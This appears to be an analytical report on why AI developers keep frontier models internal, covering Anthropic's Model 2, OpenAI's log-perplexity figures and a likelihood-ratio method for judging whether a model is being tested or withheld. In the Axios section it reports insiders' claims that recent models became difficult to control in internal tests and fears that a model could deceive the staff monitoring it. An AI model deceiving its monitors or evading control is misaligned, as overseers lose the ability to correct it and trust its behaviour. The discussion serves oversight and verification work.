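The restricted models of 2026 all had some users outside the companies that built them. But when Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August 2026, only its own staff could use the model, and they relied on it for much of their work.

### Anthropic's Model 2

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the 186-page risk report, published on 14 August, that revealed Model 2. The report covers two internal models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely inside or outside the company, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a noticeable improvement for internal work.

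Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of its "exploratory versions", which it never meant to release. But in the risk report, it wrote that it used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with software tools) and data generation.

Both statements can be true, since the first is about why Anthropic built the model and the second is about how staff used it once it worked. But "exploratory" describes Model 1, which few people used, better than it describes Model 2, which the company used alongside Mythos 5 for everyday work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows how much Model 2 mattered. Its chapter on misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers all other models in about a page.

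According to Assodigitale's *Anthropic completa Model 2 ma ne limita l'uso ai soli processi interni* (2026), Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plan to release it. The company reviewed the model before approving it for internal use and found no evidence that it was less well aligned than Mythos 5. A company planning a launch would have needed the remaining tests, so Model 2 was in internal deployment without an intended release. To call it strategically withheld, an outsider would also have to know that Anthropic could have afforded to sell it, and why it chose not to.

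### The safety explanation

OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a summary that the site labels as AI-generated, attributes the decision to growing concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. Assodigitale likewise links the decision to the need for caution with advanced models.

Anthropic's own wording is more reserved. The sentence Axios quotes from the risk report, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally", gives no reason. Thezvi went through the report section by section and still had to guess that Model 2 might be highly specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers. That he had to guess suggests Anthropic did not plainly state a motive.

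The safety explanation may have come from connecting two separate statements. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader could easily assume that this change was the reason for the news about Model 2.

Misalignment would also be an odd reason to keep Model 2 internal. According to Anthropic's report, catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. Keeping Model 2 inside and giving it a large share of the work would therefore do little to reduce that risk.

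Misuse by customers is a more plausible reason to keep the model internal, because criminals outside the company can't use a model they have no access to. But Anthropic already had a way to manage misuse, and could have prepared Model 2 for the same kind of split release as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The missing tests suggest that Anthropic never seriously considered a launch. That is consistent with what it told Axios, but equally consistent with an early decision to keep the model for its own advantage.

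The word "currently" also leaves room for Anthropic to change its mind. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝"私藏核武器"，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) notes that in April Anthropic had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview either, and then launched Fable 5. The article expects Anthropic to do the same with Model 2. The comparison is imperfect, because in April Anthropic had said which safeguards it was waiting for.

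### How far ahead Model 2 was

Two of Anthropic's measurements give very different impressions of the model. One is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The other, CoBench, measures how often a model succeeds at tasks taken from Anthropic's research and development.

| | Capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
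| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's human researchers | – | 85% |

新智元 got the three index scores from a social media user called prinz, but thezvi independently gives the same 1.5-point difference between Mythos 5 and Model 2. He estimates that this is only about a month of progress.

The scores of the two Mythos models allow a rough check of the "about a month" figure. The index rose by 2.38 points between Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, and Mythos 5, which it released nine weeks later. At that pace, another 1.5 points would take nearly six weeks, so the figure is reasonable. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and launch dates don't show when Anthropic finished training either of them.

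On CoBench, Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5, closing more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and the human researchers. Part of this lead arises because Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, which Model 2 beat by eight points. The lead can't sensibly be converted into months from these figures, because the score fell from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

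The index and CoBench give different results mainly because an index of general ability hardly changes when a model improves at only one kind of work. If an index were a simple average of 20 tests, a gain of 12.5 points on one test alone would raise it by only about 0.6. Anthropic's index is more complicated, but the same thing happens to some extent. According to 新智元, Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5 in some fields and weaker in others.

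Thezvi suspects that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because it was building the model for internal work. If so, the index understates how useful Model 2 was to Anthropic, and CoBench overstates how much better it would have been for ordinary customers. For example, a model that is excellent at Anthropic's research code might be no better than Mythos 5 at drafting a contract.

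Tests can also stop measuring progress. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability. When a model already solves nearly every task in a test, a better model can barely score higher.

Anthropic added that Model 2 was a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Thezvi inferred from this that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. That seems too strong, because Anthropic said only that the improvement was smaller than a very large one.

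The effect on research was also limited. Claude already wrote the great majority of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, but 新智元 reports that, in Anthropic's view, AI had clearly sped up its research and development without doubling the pace. Anthropic also said its models had not replaced its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones.

### Whether later models caught up

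Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks after Mythos 5. If the capability index had kept rising at its spring pace, a model released that day would have scored about 164.5, well above Model 2. This is only a projection, but it suggests that a 1.5-point lead could disappear quickly.

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model met or exceeded Mythos 5 on its internal hacking tests and had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. This doesn't settle the matter, because the comparison with released models leaves out Model 2, which Anthropic hadn't released.

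Mythos 5.1 might also have learned from Model 2. Anthropic generated data with Model 2 and trained Mythos 5.1 partly on other models' outputs, but this doesn't show that those outputs came from Model 2. Customers could plausibly have benefited this way from a model they never had access to, which would make the lack of a release matter less to them.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

People suspected Anthropic of something similar in 2024. In June it said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in a new family, later that year, but it never did. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it performed well. According to the firm, Anthropic found it more useful to have Opus generate training data and grade answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it was selling, than to release Opus.

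Anthropic has never confirmed SemiAnalysis's report. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that, contrary to some rumours, training 3.5 Sonnet had not involved any larger or more expensive model. He and SemiAnalysis may have meant different versions, because Anthropic had released an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic used a large, expensive model to improve a cheaper one that it could sell. It would also have abandoned a planned launch, because it had promised customers Claude 3.5 Opus. By contrast, Anthropic says it never planned to launch Model 2.

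### Unreleased mathematics models

Mathematics provides some of the best public evidence about unreleased models, because a company can publish a proof without giving anyone access to the model. OpenAI did this with its unit distance result in the spring of 2026. Mills mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model later helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

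OpenAI had been evaluating its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki recalls that the results became groundbreaking after the company upgraded to a stronger model, with answers to long-standing questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. The work both tested the model and produced new mathematics, so readers can't tell from the proofs whether OpenAI was preparing the model for release.

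A correct proof is good evidence of what a model can do at its best. To judge how reliable the model is, outsiders would also need to know how many problems it failed to solve, how much computing power it used and how much mathematicians helped it. A model could produce hundreds of valuable proofs and still be too slow or erratic to sell.

Anthropic's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis calls for more caution. Mathematicians have tried for more than 150 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Mills mentions the proof, and the research version of Claude behind it, only in passing in an article about safety. After a proof is presented, the Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize.

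Even if the proof is correct, the mathematician may have done much of the work. There is also no good reason to assume this research version was Model 2. Anthropic trains many exploratory models, and the risk report that described Model 2 covered only the period up to 15 July.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that covers several years of its models, including internal ones. Pachocki's essay gives their log-perplexity, which is a model's average error when it predicts the next token. A lower figure means better predictions. For a text of *N* tokens, the formula is

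*L = −(1/N) × [ln P(1) + ln P(2) + … + ln P(N)]*

Here *P(1)* is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, *P(2)* is the probability it gave to the actual second token after seeing the first, and so on. If the model had been certain of every correct token, each probability would be 1, so each logarithm and *L* would be 0.

Raising *e* to the power of −*L* turns *L* back into a probability. This probability is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the right tokens, which confident mistakes lower more than they lower an ordinary average. For example, if a model gives the right token 90% in one place and 10% in another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%.

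| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | about 0.76 | 47% |

These percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. With base-2 logarithms, the figures would be 53% for GPT-4 and 59% for the mathematics model.

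An improvement from 40% to 47% compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens the mathematics model would give the correct text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 would. Better prediction also tends to bring other abilities. To predict the next line of a program well, for example, a model has to learn a good deal about what the program is for.

The text for this test is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of its training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model that had seen the text could score well from memory. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI researchers saying that their internal code works so well as a test because they know it isn't public, and joking that a model is its loss on that code.

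OpenAI had used this kind of measurement for years. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal code from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as *L(C) = aC^b + c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is the error that more computing would not remove. OpenAI could therefore forecast a future model's loss, but Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

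He now expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes his proposal that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, then a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. GPT-6.2 was OpenAI's newest public model, so by OpenAI's own measurement the company had a better model internally. The mathematics model, which Pachocki identifies by its score of about 0.76, may not be the internal model at the end of the chart.

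### Objections to the metric

Log-perplexity measures only pretraining, so it largely misses the improvement from later training, including training models to reason through a problem before answering. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is much more capable. Someone who had only these scores would conclude that OpenAI made almost no progress from 2023 to late 2025.

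This matters for unreleased models because a company can have a much better base model and still lack a finished product. It could also keep back a version that reasons much better than the one on sale but has the same log-perplexity because both came from the same base model.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because their models may use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Larger tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model divides a passage into 300 tokens with an average error of 0.9, for a total of 270, and another divides it into 250 tokens with an average error of 1.0, for a total of 250. The second model predicted the passage better because its total error is lower, even though its log-perplexity, the average error per token, is higher.

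OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Microsoft avoided the tokenizer problem by using the same tokenizer as OpenAI. It also used OpenAI's test text, with permission, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and said this was roughly similar to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most developers have neither OpenAI's test text nor its tokenizer. Suleyman suggested that they could instead measure the error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

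Even with a common tokenizer, the score would still depend on which text is used. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark from 546 kinds of English text and code so that researchers would not have to assume that a score on one kind applies to others. OpenAI's code is a sensible test for a company that wants to automate programming, but a weaker test of how well a model understands medicine or Portuguese.

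Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that predicts text well will also predict common errors well. Thezvi adds that OpenAI was improving many things at once, so the mathematical breakthroughs and the better score may have coincided without one causing the other.

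Pachocki concedes several of these limits. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his warning that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of the text can't be predicted. If that score were 0.5, the improvement from GPT-4 to the mathematics model would have removed 37% of the avoidable error, and if it were 0.7, 71%. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest score to bring larger jumps in ability, so a small gap in score between an internal model and a public one could mean a large difference in ability.

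The figures are most convincing as a comparison of OpenAI's recent models with one another. They support the claim that the company's best internal base model was ahead of its public one in November 2026, but they can't show how much better a finished version would have been.

### The Axios report of November 2026

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Mills published her report of far more powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the companies told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that recent advances had made these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

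With so many sources, the debate is very likely real. The number of sources is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because employees of the same two companies may have heard about the same few incidents, and alarmed people may be more willing to speak to a journalist. "Far more powerful" could mean a large lead in mathematics or in everything, and the sources gave no measurement to show which.

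OpenAI's figures partly support the sources, since they show a stronger internal base model. Model 2 is a reason for caution, because in August it was the strongest model Anthropic had disclosed and was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on the general index. Anthropic could have built a much stronger model by November, but the August figures don't show one.

Neither company denied that such models existed in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company is responsible for its own use of models as well as for what it releases. Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

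Mills describes a solution that some people favor, which is to keep the strongest models inside the leading companies and give outsiders access through products for businesses, science and mathematics. Anthropic's reply is a fair answer to this proposal. Keeping the models inside would limit misuse by customers, but it wouldn't help if a model deceived the employees who were supposed to monitor it, as several of her sources feared, or prevent another incident like the Hugging Face attack.

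The sources' account supplies a motive, which was missing in the case of Model 2. If the companies are holding models back only until they can control them, they are delaying release for lack of a safeguard. But the delay could be very long, because some insiders doubt a technical solution exists. The internal-only policy under debate goes further, since even a model that passed every test would remain internal.

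### Converting a gap into months

Commentators often convert a capability gap into a length of time, because "a month ahead" is easier to understand than "1.5 points". They divide the gap by the rate at which models have been improving. Epoch AI did something similar with hacking tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's general index, Model 2 was only a month or so ahead of Mythos 5. A lead in months therefore applies only to the abilities the test measures.

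The answer also depends heavily on the period used to calculate the pace. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.15 from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the mathematics model, which existed by November 2026. That is an average of 0.0034 a month over 44 months. But GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4, so nearly all of the fall came within about 11 months, at a rate of 0.014 a month.

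If an internal model is 0.02 ahead of the public one, its lead is about six months at the long-term pace of progress, or about six weeks at the 2026 pace. The six-week figure is more useful for guessing when the public will get an equally good model, provided OpenAI's progress doesn't slow down again. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the faster progress mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

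A gap can also grow without any change in a company's release policy. If a company always tests a model for three months before launch and keeps improving its internal models in the meantime, the gap at launch is three months' progress. That would be 0.01 at OpenAI's long-term pace and 0.04 at the pace of 2026, so the public would be four times as far behind after the same amount of testing.

A small gap between a company's internal and public models doesn't show that the company is willing to share its best work. If its research has stalled, it might refuse to release anything for a year and still have internal models only slightly better than its public ones.

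The size of a gap is therefore weak evidence of why it exists. Model 2's 1.5-point lead would have been the same if Anthropic had been finishing its safety tests, saving chips or protecting its advantage over OpenAI. The decision not to run the full set of release tests was better evidence than either score, because a company that intends to launch a model soon has to run them.

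## What outsiders can observe, and how much each signal shows

The fact that Anthropic skipped release tests for Model 2 was better evidence of its plans for the model than the size of the model's lead was. Outsiders can judge any signal by comparing how often it would appear if the company were testing the model with how often it would appear if the company were withholding the model.

### The likelihood ratio

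The likelihood ratio turns this comparison into a number:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the signal if the model is withheld / probability of the signal if the model is in testing*

Suppose a signal appears for 60% of withheld models and 20% of models in testing. Its ratio is 3, so an outsider who sees it should triple the odds of withholding. An outsider who looks for it and doesn't find it should halve the odds, because the signal is missing for 40% of withheld models and 80% of models in testing, a ratio of 0.5. A signal that is equally common in both groups, however dramatic, has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the odds.

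The rule for updating is:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds of withholding before the outsider considers the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of 1 to 9 mean a probability of 10%.

Outsiders have to estimate the ratios by judgement because nobody has a large collection of unreleased models whose full history is public. A signal is weak if it less than doubles the odds of withholding, moderate if it multiplies them by between 2 and 5, and strong if it multiplies them by more than 5. The same scale applies in reverse to signals of testing, so a strong one cuts the odds of withholding to less than a fifth of what they were.

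Some researchers have published lists of signs to look for, mostly with international treaties in mind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews for gaining confidence that nobody is developing AI in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial records of hiring and chip rentals, clues that researchers leave in public, and sting operations. These lists can help find a hidden project, but most of the signs on them are weak evidence of motive, because a company hires researchers and rents chips whether it plans to sell the resulting model or keep it.

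### Elapsed time

A delay before release is very weak evidence of withholding at first, because routine testing also takes time, but it can become strong evidence as it lengthens. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of models in testing and 95% of withheld models are still unreleased a month after training. A delay of a month is then only slightly more likely for a withheld model. If the shares after 18 months are 3% and 30%, a delay that long is 10 times as likely for a withheld model.

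Outsiders can't easily tell how long a delay before release is normal. The only well-dated case, GPT-4, took about seven months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that internal use typically lasts weeks or months and has probably become shorter for recent models. *Model access for third-parties* offers a guess that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and predicts that the delay will grow as governments take part in release decisions and models need more vetting. If both are right, an outsider who judges a new model's delay by an old one's could mistake routine testing for withholding, or the reverse.

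Long waits before release can have innocent causes, such as a pause in training or a late delivery of chips. OpenAI took more than a year to release Voice Engine to the public, apparently out of caution. A company can hide a long wait by not saying when training ended, or by training an old model a little further and giving it a new name.

Outsiders can sometimes use published claims to estimate when a model was finished. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had "ever trained". If that was accurate, Model 2 wasn't finished yet. The finished model was therefore at most about nine weeks old when Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August, so the wait by itself gave no reason for suspicion.

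### A stated release condition

A company that is testing a model should be able to explain what it is waiting for. If it is withholding the model, it may give no condition for release, or one too vague for anyone to tell whether the model has met it.

Anthropic made the release of Mythos-level models conditional on better safeguards. The condition was loose, but outsiders could follow the company's progress toward meeting it. On 28 May Anthropic reported "swift progress" on the safeguards and said it would release models of this class to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Fable 5 came out 12 days later. A company that intended to keep the capability for itself would have had little reason to promise customers a release within weeks and then deliver it.

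The drafts leaked in March contained another condition for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that they described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic was working to make it much more efficient first. Outsiders could watch for the launch of new safeguards, but they could not measure Anthropic's serving costs. A company could use a condition like this to delay release for as long as it wanted.

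If a company doesn't say what condition a model must meet before release, that is only moderate evidence of withholding. Engineers may not yet know how to fix a fault, lawyers may advise against making promises, and managers may not want rivals to know when a launch is coming. A stated condition is easy to fake, since a company can keep adding requirements after the model meets the first ones. It becomes strong evidence of testing if the company names a measurable result in advance and outsiders can check it.

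### Use inside the company

Heavy use by staff fits both explanations. OpenAI's engineers, for example, relied on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI sold it.

How employees use an unreleased model is more informative than how much they use it. If the company is testing the model for release, outsiders would expect monitored use that grows as the launch approaches, along with work on customer features, prices and documentation. If the company is withholding it, they would expect employees to depend on the model for months while nobody does this preparatory work. A list of tasks like the one Anthropic gave for Model 2 doesn't show which is happening, because an employee who uses a model for coding may also be testing it by reporting its faults.

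Inspectors with access to a data centre could learn a bit more. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), measurements such as power draw may show whether chips are developing an AI model or running a finished one. But a chip answering an employee's question would probably look much the same as one answering a customer's, so inspectors would still need the company's records to tell the two apart.

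A company can also describe everyday work with a model as a "trial", or let only a few people use it. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* thinks leading companies may eventually restrict their best models to an increasingly narrow group of staff, possibly in secret. Withholding would then look like early testing. Heavy internal use is at most a moderate signal of withholding, and usually a weak one.

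### Published results

When a company publishes a result that no public model could have achieved, outsiders learn that it has a better model, but not why the company hasn't released it. The several-month wait for OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model, for example, could equally have been caused by long testing or by a decision to withhold the model.

A company may have an innocent reason for not releasing a research model, because a system that is excellent at proofs may be poor at everything else. A company can also exaggerate its lead by publishing only its successes, or hide it by publishing nothing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, though, interviewees mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities as one of the pressures against keeping advances internal.

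A company's wording can also reveal that an unreleased model exists. In June, Anthropic made a claim about general ability that covered every model it had "ever trained". In September, after disclosing Model 2, it praised Mythos 5.1's cyber capabilities but compared them only with those of "any model we have released". The two claims were about different abilities, so the change may only reflect who drafted the sentence. Published results and phrases like these are strong evidence that a better model exists but weak evidence of withholding.

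### Outside testers and paying partners

A developer that asks evaluators to test a model before a launch and publishes what they find is probably preparing to release the model. For example, according to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, METR stated that OpenAI had given it access to GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, for a pre-deployment evaluation. Another commenter distinguished access to study a model from access to use it for one's own research. Access to study a model fits testing well, provided the study is meant to inform a release decision.

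That condition matters because outsiders may study a model that nobody plans to sell. One commenter recalled that around 2023 OpenAI readily gave researchers access to GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training, but few wanted it because the finished version was so much more useful. METR's November 2026 agreement to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run also concerns the safety of training, whether or not the run leads to a product.

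Outsiders can't easily tell why testers are silent. A commenter familiar with METR's practice wrote that, as far as he knew, it had publicly described its levels of access only for models whose evaluations it had published. He guessed that if a developer denied METR the access it needed to an unannounced model, METR would complain privately and wait until release to comment publicly, but would alert the government if it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe. Others suggested that testers might stay quiet to avoid attracting hackers or to spare the developer many similar requests. Some objected that evaluators shouldn't protect developers in this way.

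Silence from testers is weak evidence of withholding. If they normally wait for a release before they speak, the public may never hear from them about a model that is never released. If a company publishes that it gave testers access to inform a launch decision, that is moderate evidence of testing, but the company could have commissioned a small evaluation mainly for appearances.

If partners keep paying for an unreleased model, it presumably works, and the company can afford to serve at least that many people. This makes it harder for the company to claim that the model is unfinished. Testing would probably involve a short trial that leads to wider access, whereas withholding looks more like a lasting arrangement in which the company chooses the customers and limits what they may do.

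Restricted paid access is moderate evidence of withholding if it continues with no sign of a wider launch. The main innocent explanation is a shortage of chips, and a company can disguise a permanent restriction by calling it a "preview". The leaked drafts about Mythos fit a staged release. According to The Decoder, the first customers were to evaluate cybersecurity uses, and API access would then expand gradually. Anthropic added partners but never opened Mythos Preview itself to the public.

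### Staff accounts and leaks

The value of a leak depends on what it contains. If staff complain that managers shortened the tests, the company is probably trying to release the model. If they say managers cancelled the launch of a finished model to protect the company's lead, withholding is much more likely. Leaks that express only general anxiety about powerful models are consistent with either routine testing or withholding.

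A document written before the public took an interest is better evidence than a later explanation, because the company had less reason to defend itself when writing it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leak exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, including two versions of the Mythos announcement, one of which named the model Capybara. Fortune (2026) quoted a passage beginning "In preparing to release Claude Capybara, we want to act with extra caution". The draft also said the model wasn't ready for general release. These lines suggest that in March Anthropic was planning an eventual release, though they come from a draft announcement.

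Employees' accounts can be honest but wrong, since someone on a research team may not know that a product team is preparing a launch. A company can also encourage a flattering leak, or discourage all leaks with confidentiality agreements and restricted access. An anonymous account of someone's impressions is a weak signal, but a dated document that records a release decision can be a strong one.

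News stories that share a source can easily be mistaken for independent evidence. Articles in Axios, SiliconANGLE and Xataka (*Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*) all relied on the same risk report for their accounts of Model 2. A reader of one learns very little about Anthropic's motives from the other two, unless a reporter has found a new source.

### What later happened to the model

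The best signal is whether the company releases the model once its conditions for release are met, and this usually comes last. If a company promises to release a model when a certain safeguard is ready, and releases it soon after, it was very probably testing. If the model passes its tests and the company still doesn't release it, the only thing left to check is whether the company could have afforded to.

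The timing of a release is better evidence of why a model was held back than the release itself, because a company can withhold a model until a rival launches something similar, then sell it and say that testing has just finished. Outsiders should look at what changed immediately before the launch. They should also compare the released version with the one staff used, since a company can sell a weakened model under the same name.

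A model that never comes out may have failed its tests or become obsolete. Developers launch new models every few weeks, and a company that finishes a better one in October has little reason to sell the one it finished in August.

A restriction can also remain after its original reason no longer applies. rud.is (2026), a cybersecurity blog, argues that Mythos 5 is still invitation-only while equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3 from a Chinese developer, are freely available. If so, the restriction does less to keep hacking skills from criminals, and outsiders should give more weight to other motives. But the blog presents the comparison as an opinion, and a company might reasonably refuse to release another dangerous model even when similar ones are available.

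### The signals compared

The table assumes that an outsider considers each signal alone.

| Signal | Expected in testing | Expected in withholding | Innocent explanation | How a company could fake or hide it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The wait ends near the usual length | The wait continues | Training pause, late chips | Conceal the start date or rename the model | Weak at first, strong after a year or more |
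| Release condition | A result that would end the wait | None, or one that keeps changing | The fix is unknown, or rivals would learn the launch date | Add new requirements | Strong for testing if outsiders can check it; its absence is moderate for withholding |
| Internal use | Monitored use alongside launch work | Everyday use without launch work | Useful work also reveals faults | Call the use a trial, or limit it to a few staff | Weak to moderate |
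| Published results | A result, then a release | A result and no release | A research model with narrow skills | Publish only successes, or nothing | Weak |
| Outside testers | Access to inform a launch decision | No access, or tests of internal risks only | Testers keep their access private | Commission a token evaluation | Moderate for testing if published; silence is weak |
| Paying partners | A short trial that widens | Lasting access for chosen customers and purposes | Shortage of chips | Call it a preview | Moderate if it persists |
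| Staff accounts and leaks | Complaints of rushed tests, launch plans | A cancelled launch of a working model | Staff know only part of the story | Plant a story, or restrict who knows | Weak for impressions, strong for dated decisions |
| Later outcome | Release soon after the tests or safeguards succeed | No release after success, or release after a rival's launch | A better model replaced it | Sell a weakened version | Strong, but late |

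The strongest signals are those a company would have to give up the most to fake. Cancelling a launch before a developer conference is a stronger signal than announcing a commitment to safety, which any company can do, because cancelling loses the company sales and publicity.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider hears of an unreleased model and starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the company is withholding it. She then learns that employees use it heavily, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and that the company has no plan to release it, which has a ratio of 4.

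*1/9 × 3 × 4 = 12/9*

Odds of 12 to 9 equal a probability of 12/21, or 57%. Two moderate signals have apparently made an unlikely explanation the more likely one.

The calculation is wrong if the two signals are related, as they probably are. A company that builds a model for its own engineers will tend to use it heavily and have no release plan. Once the outsider knows about the heavy use, the missing plan is less surprising, so it is weaker evidence of withholding. She needs the likelihood ratio for a missing plan among heavily used models only. If 60% of those being withheld and 40% of those in testing have no release plan, that ratio is 1.5.

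*1/9 × 3 × 1.5 = 4.5/9*

The probability of withholding is now 4.5/13.5, or 33%, so testing is still twice as likely. The same mistake is easy to make with five news stories about one risk report, or two dozen employees who heard about the same incident.

The starting odds matter as much as the signals. With even starting odds, the corrected evidence would give 82%. Surveys are little help in choosing those odds. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release research-capable models. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers. They were predicting what companies would do with a future kind of model, so their answers don't measure how often companies withhold models now.

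The example also leaves out models that a company builds for its own use and never intends to release. Suppose the outsider initially considers an internal tool as likely as withholding, so the odds are 9 for testing, 1 for withholding and 1 for an internal tool. Heavy use and the lack of a release plan fit an internal tool at least as well as a withheld product. If this evidence multiplies the figures for both by 4.5, the odds become 9, 4.5 and 4.5, and the probability of withholding is only 25%. To tell withholding from an internal tool, she would need other evidence, such as a cancelled launch or a memo about protecting the company's lead.

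### Cases that never come to light

Outsiders can study only the models that a company discloses or somebody leaks, and these may differ from the ones that stay secret. A company might announce a model it restricts for safety, because the announcement makes it look responsible, and say nothing about one it keeps to itself to beat its rivals. The known cases would then make safety look like a more common motive than it is.

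Hearing nothing is evidence against a secret model, and the same method shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose a secretly withheld model would become known 60% of the time. If a company has such a model, the probability of hearing nothing is 40%. If it has none, the probability is close to 100%, assuming false rumours are rare. The likelihood ratio of hearing nothing is therefore about 0.4. An outsider who initially saw a 10% chance of a secret model should lower that estimate to about 4%, and one who began at 50% should lower it to about 29%.

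Nobody can calculate the share of secret models that come to light, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. The share also depends on how long people have had to find out. An engineer may boast or complain about a model within two years, but perhaps not in its first month. If only 10% of secret models come to light in the first month, silence during that month has a ratio of 0.9 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Charnock and colleagues also warn that it may be especially difficult to judge the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models.

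Tracking computer chips would expose some secret projects but not others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. They could probably trace many of the rest too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. This limits how large a hidden data centre could be. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a hidden data centre to keep a model secret, since they can run it on chips that everyone knows they have.

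A secret model's effects on the outside world may also appear too late to be a useful signal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that AI's broader effects on society could be delayed if a developer uses its models only within one organisation, for example for AI research. During that time, there are no customers to report odd behaviour and no effects on other businesses for economists to measure.

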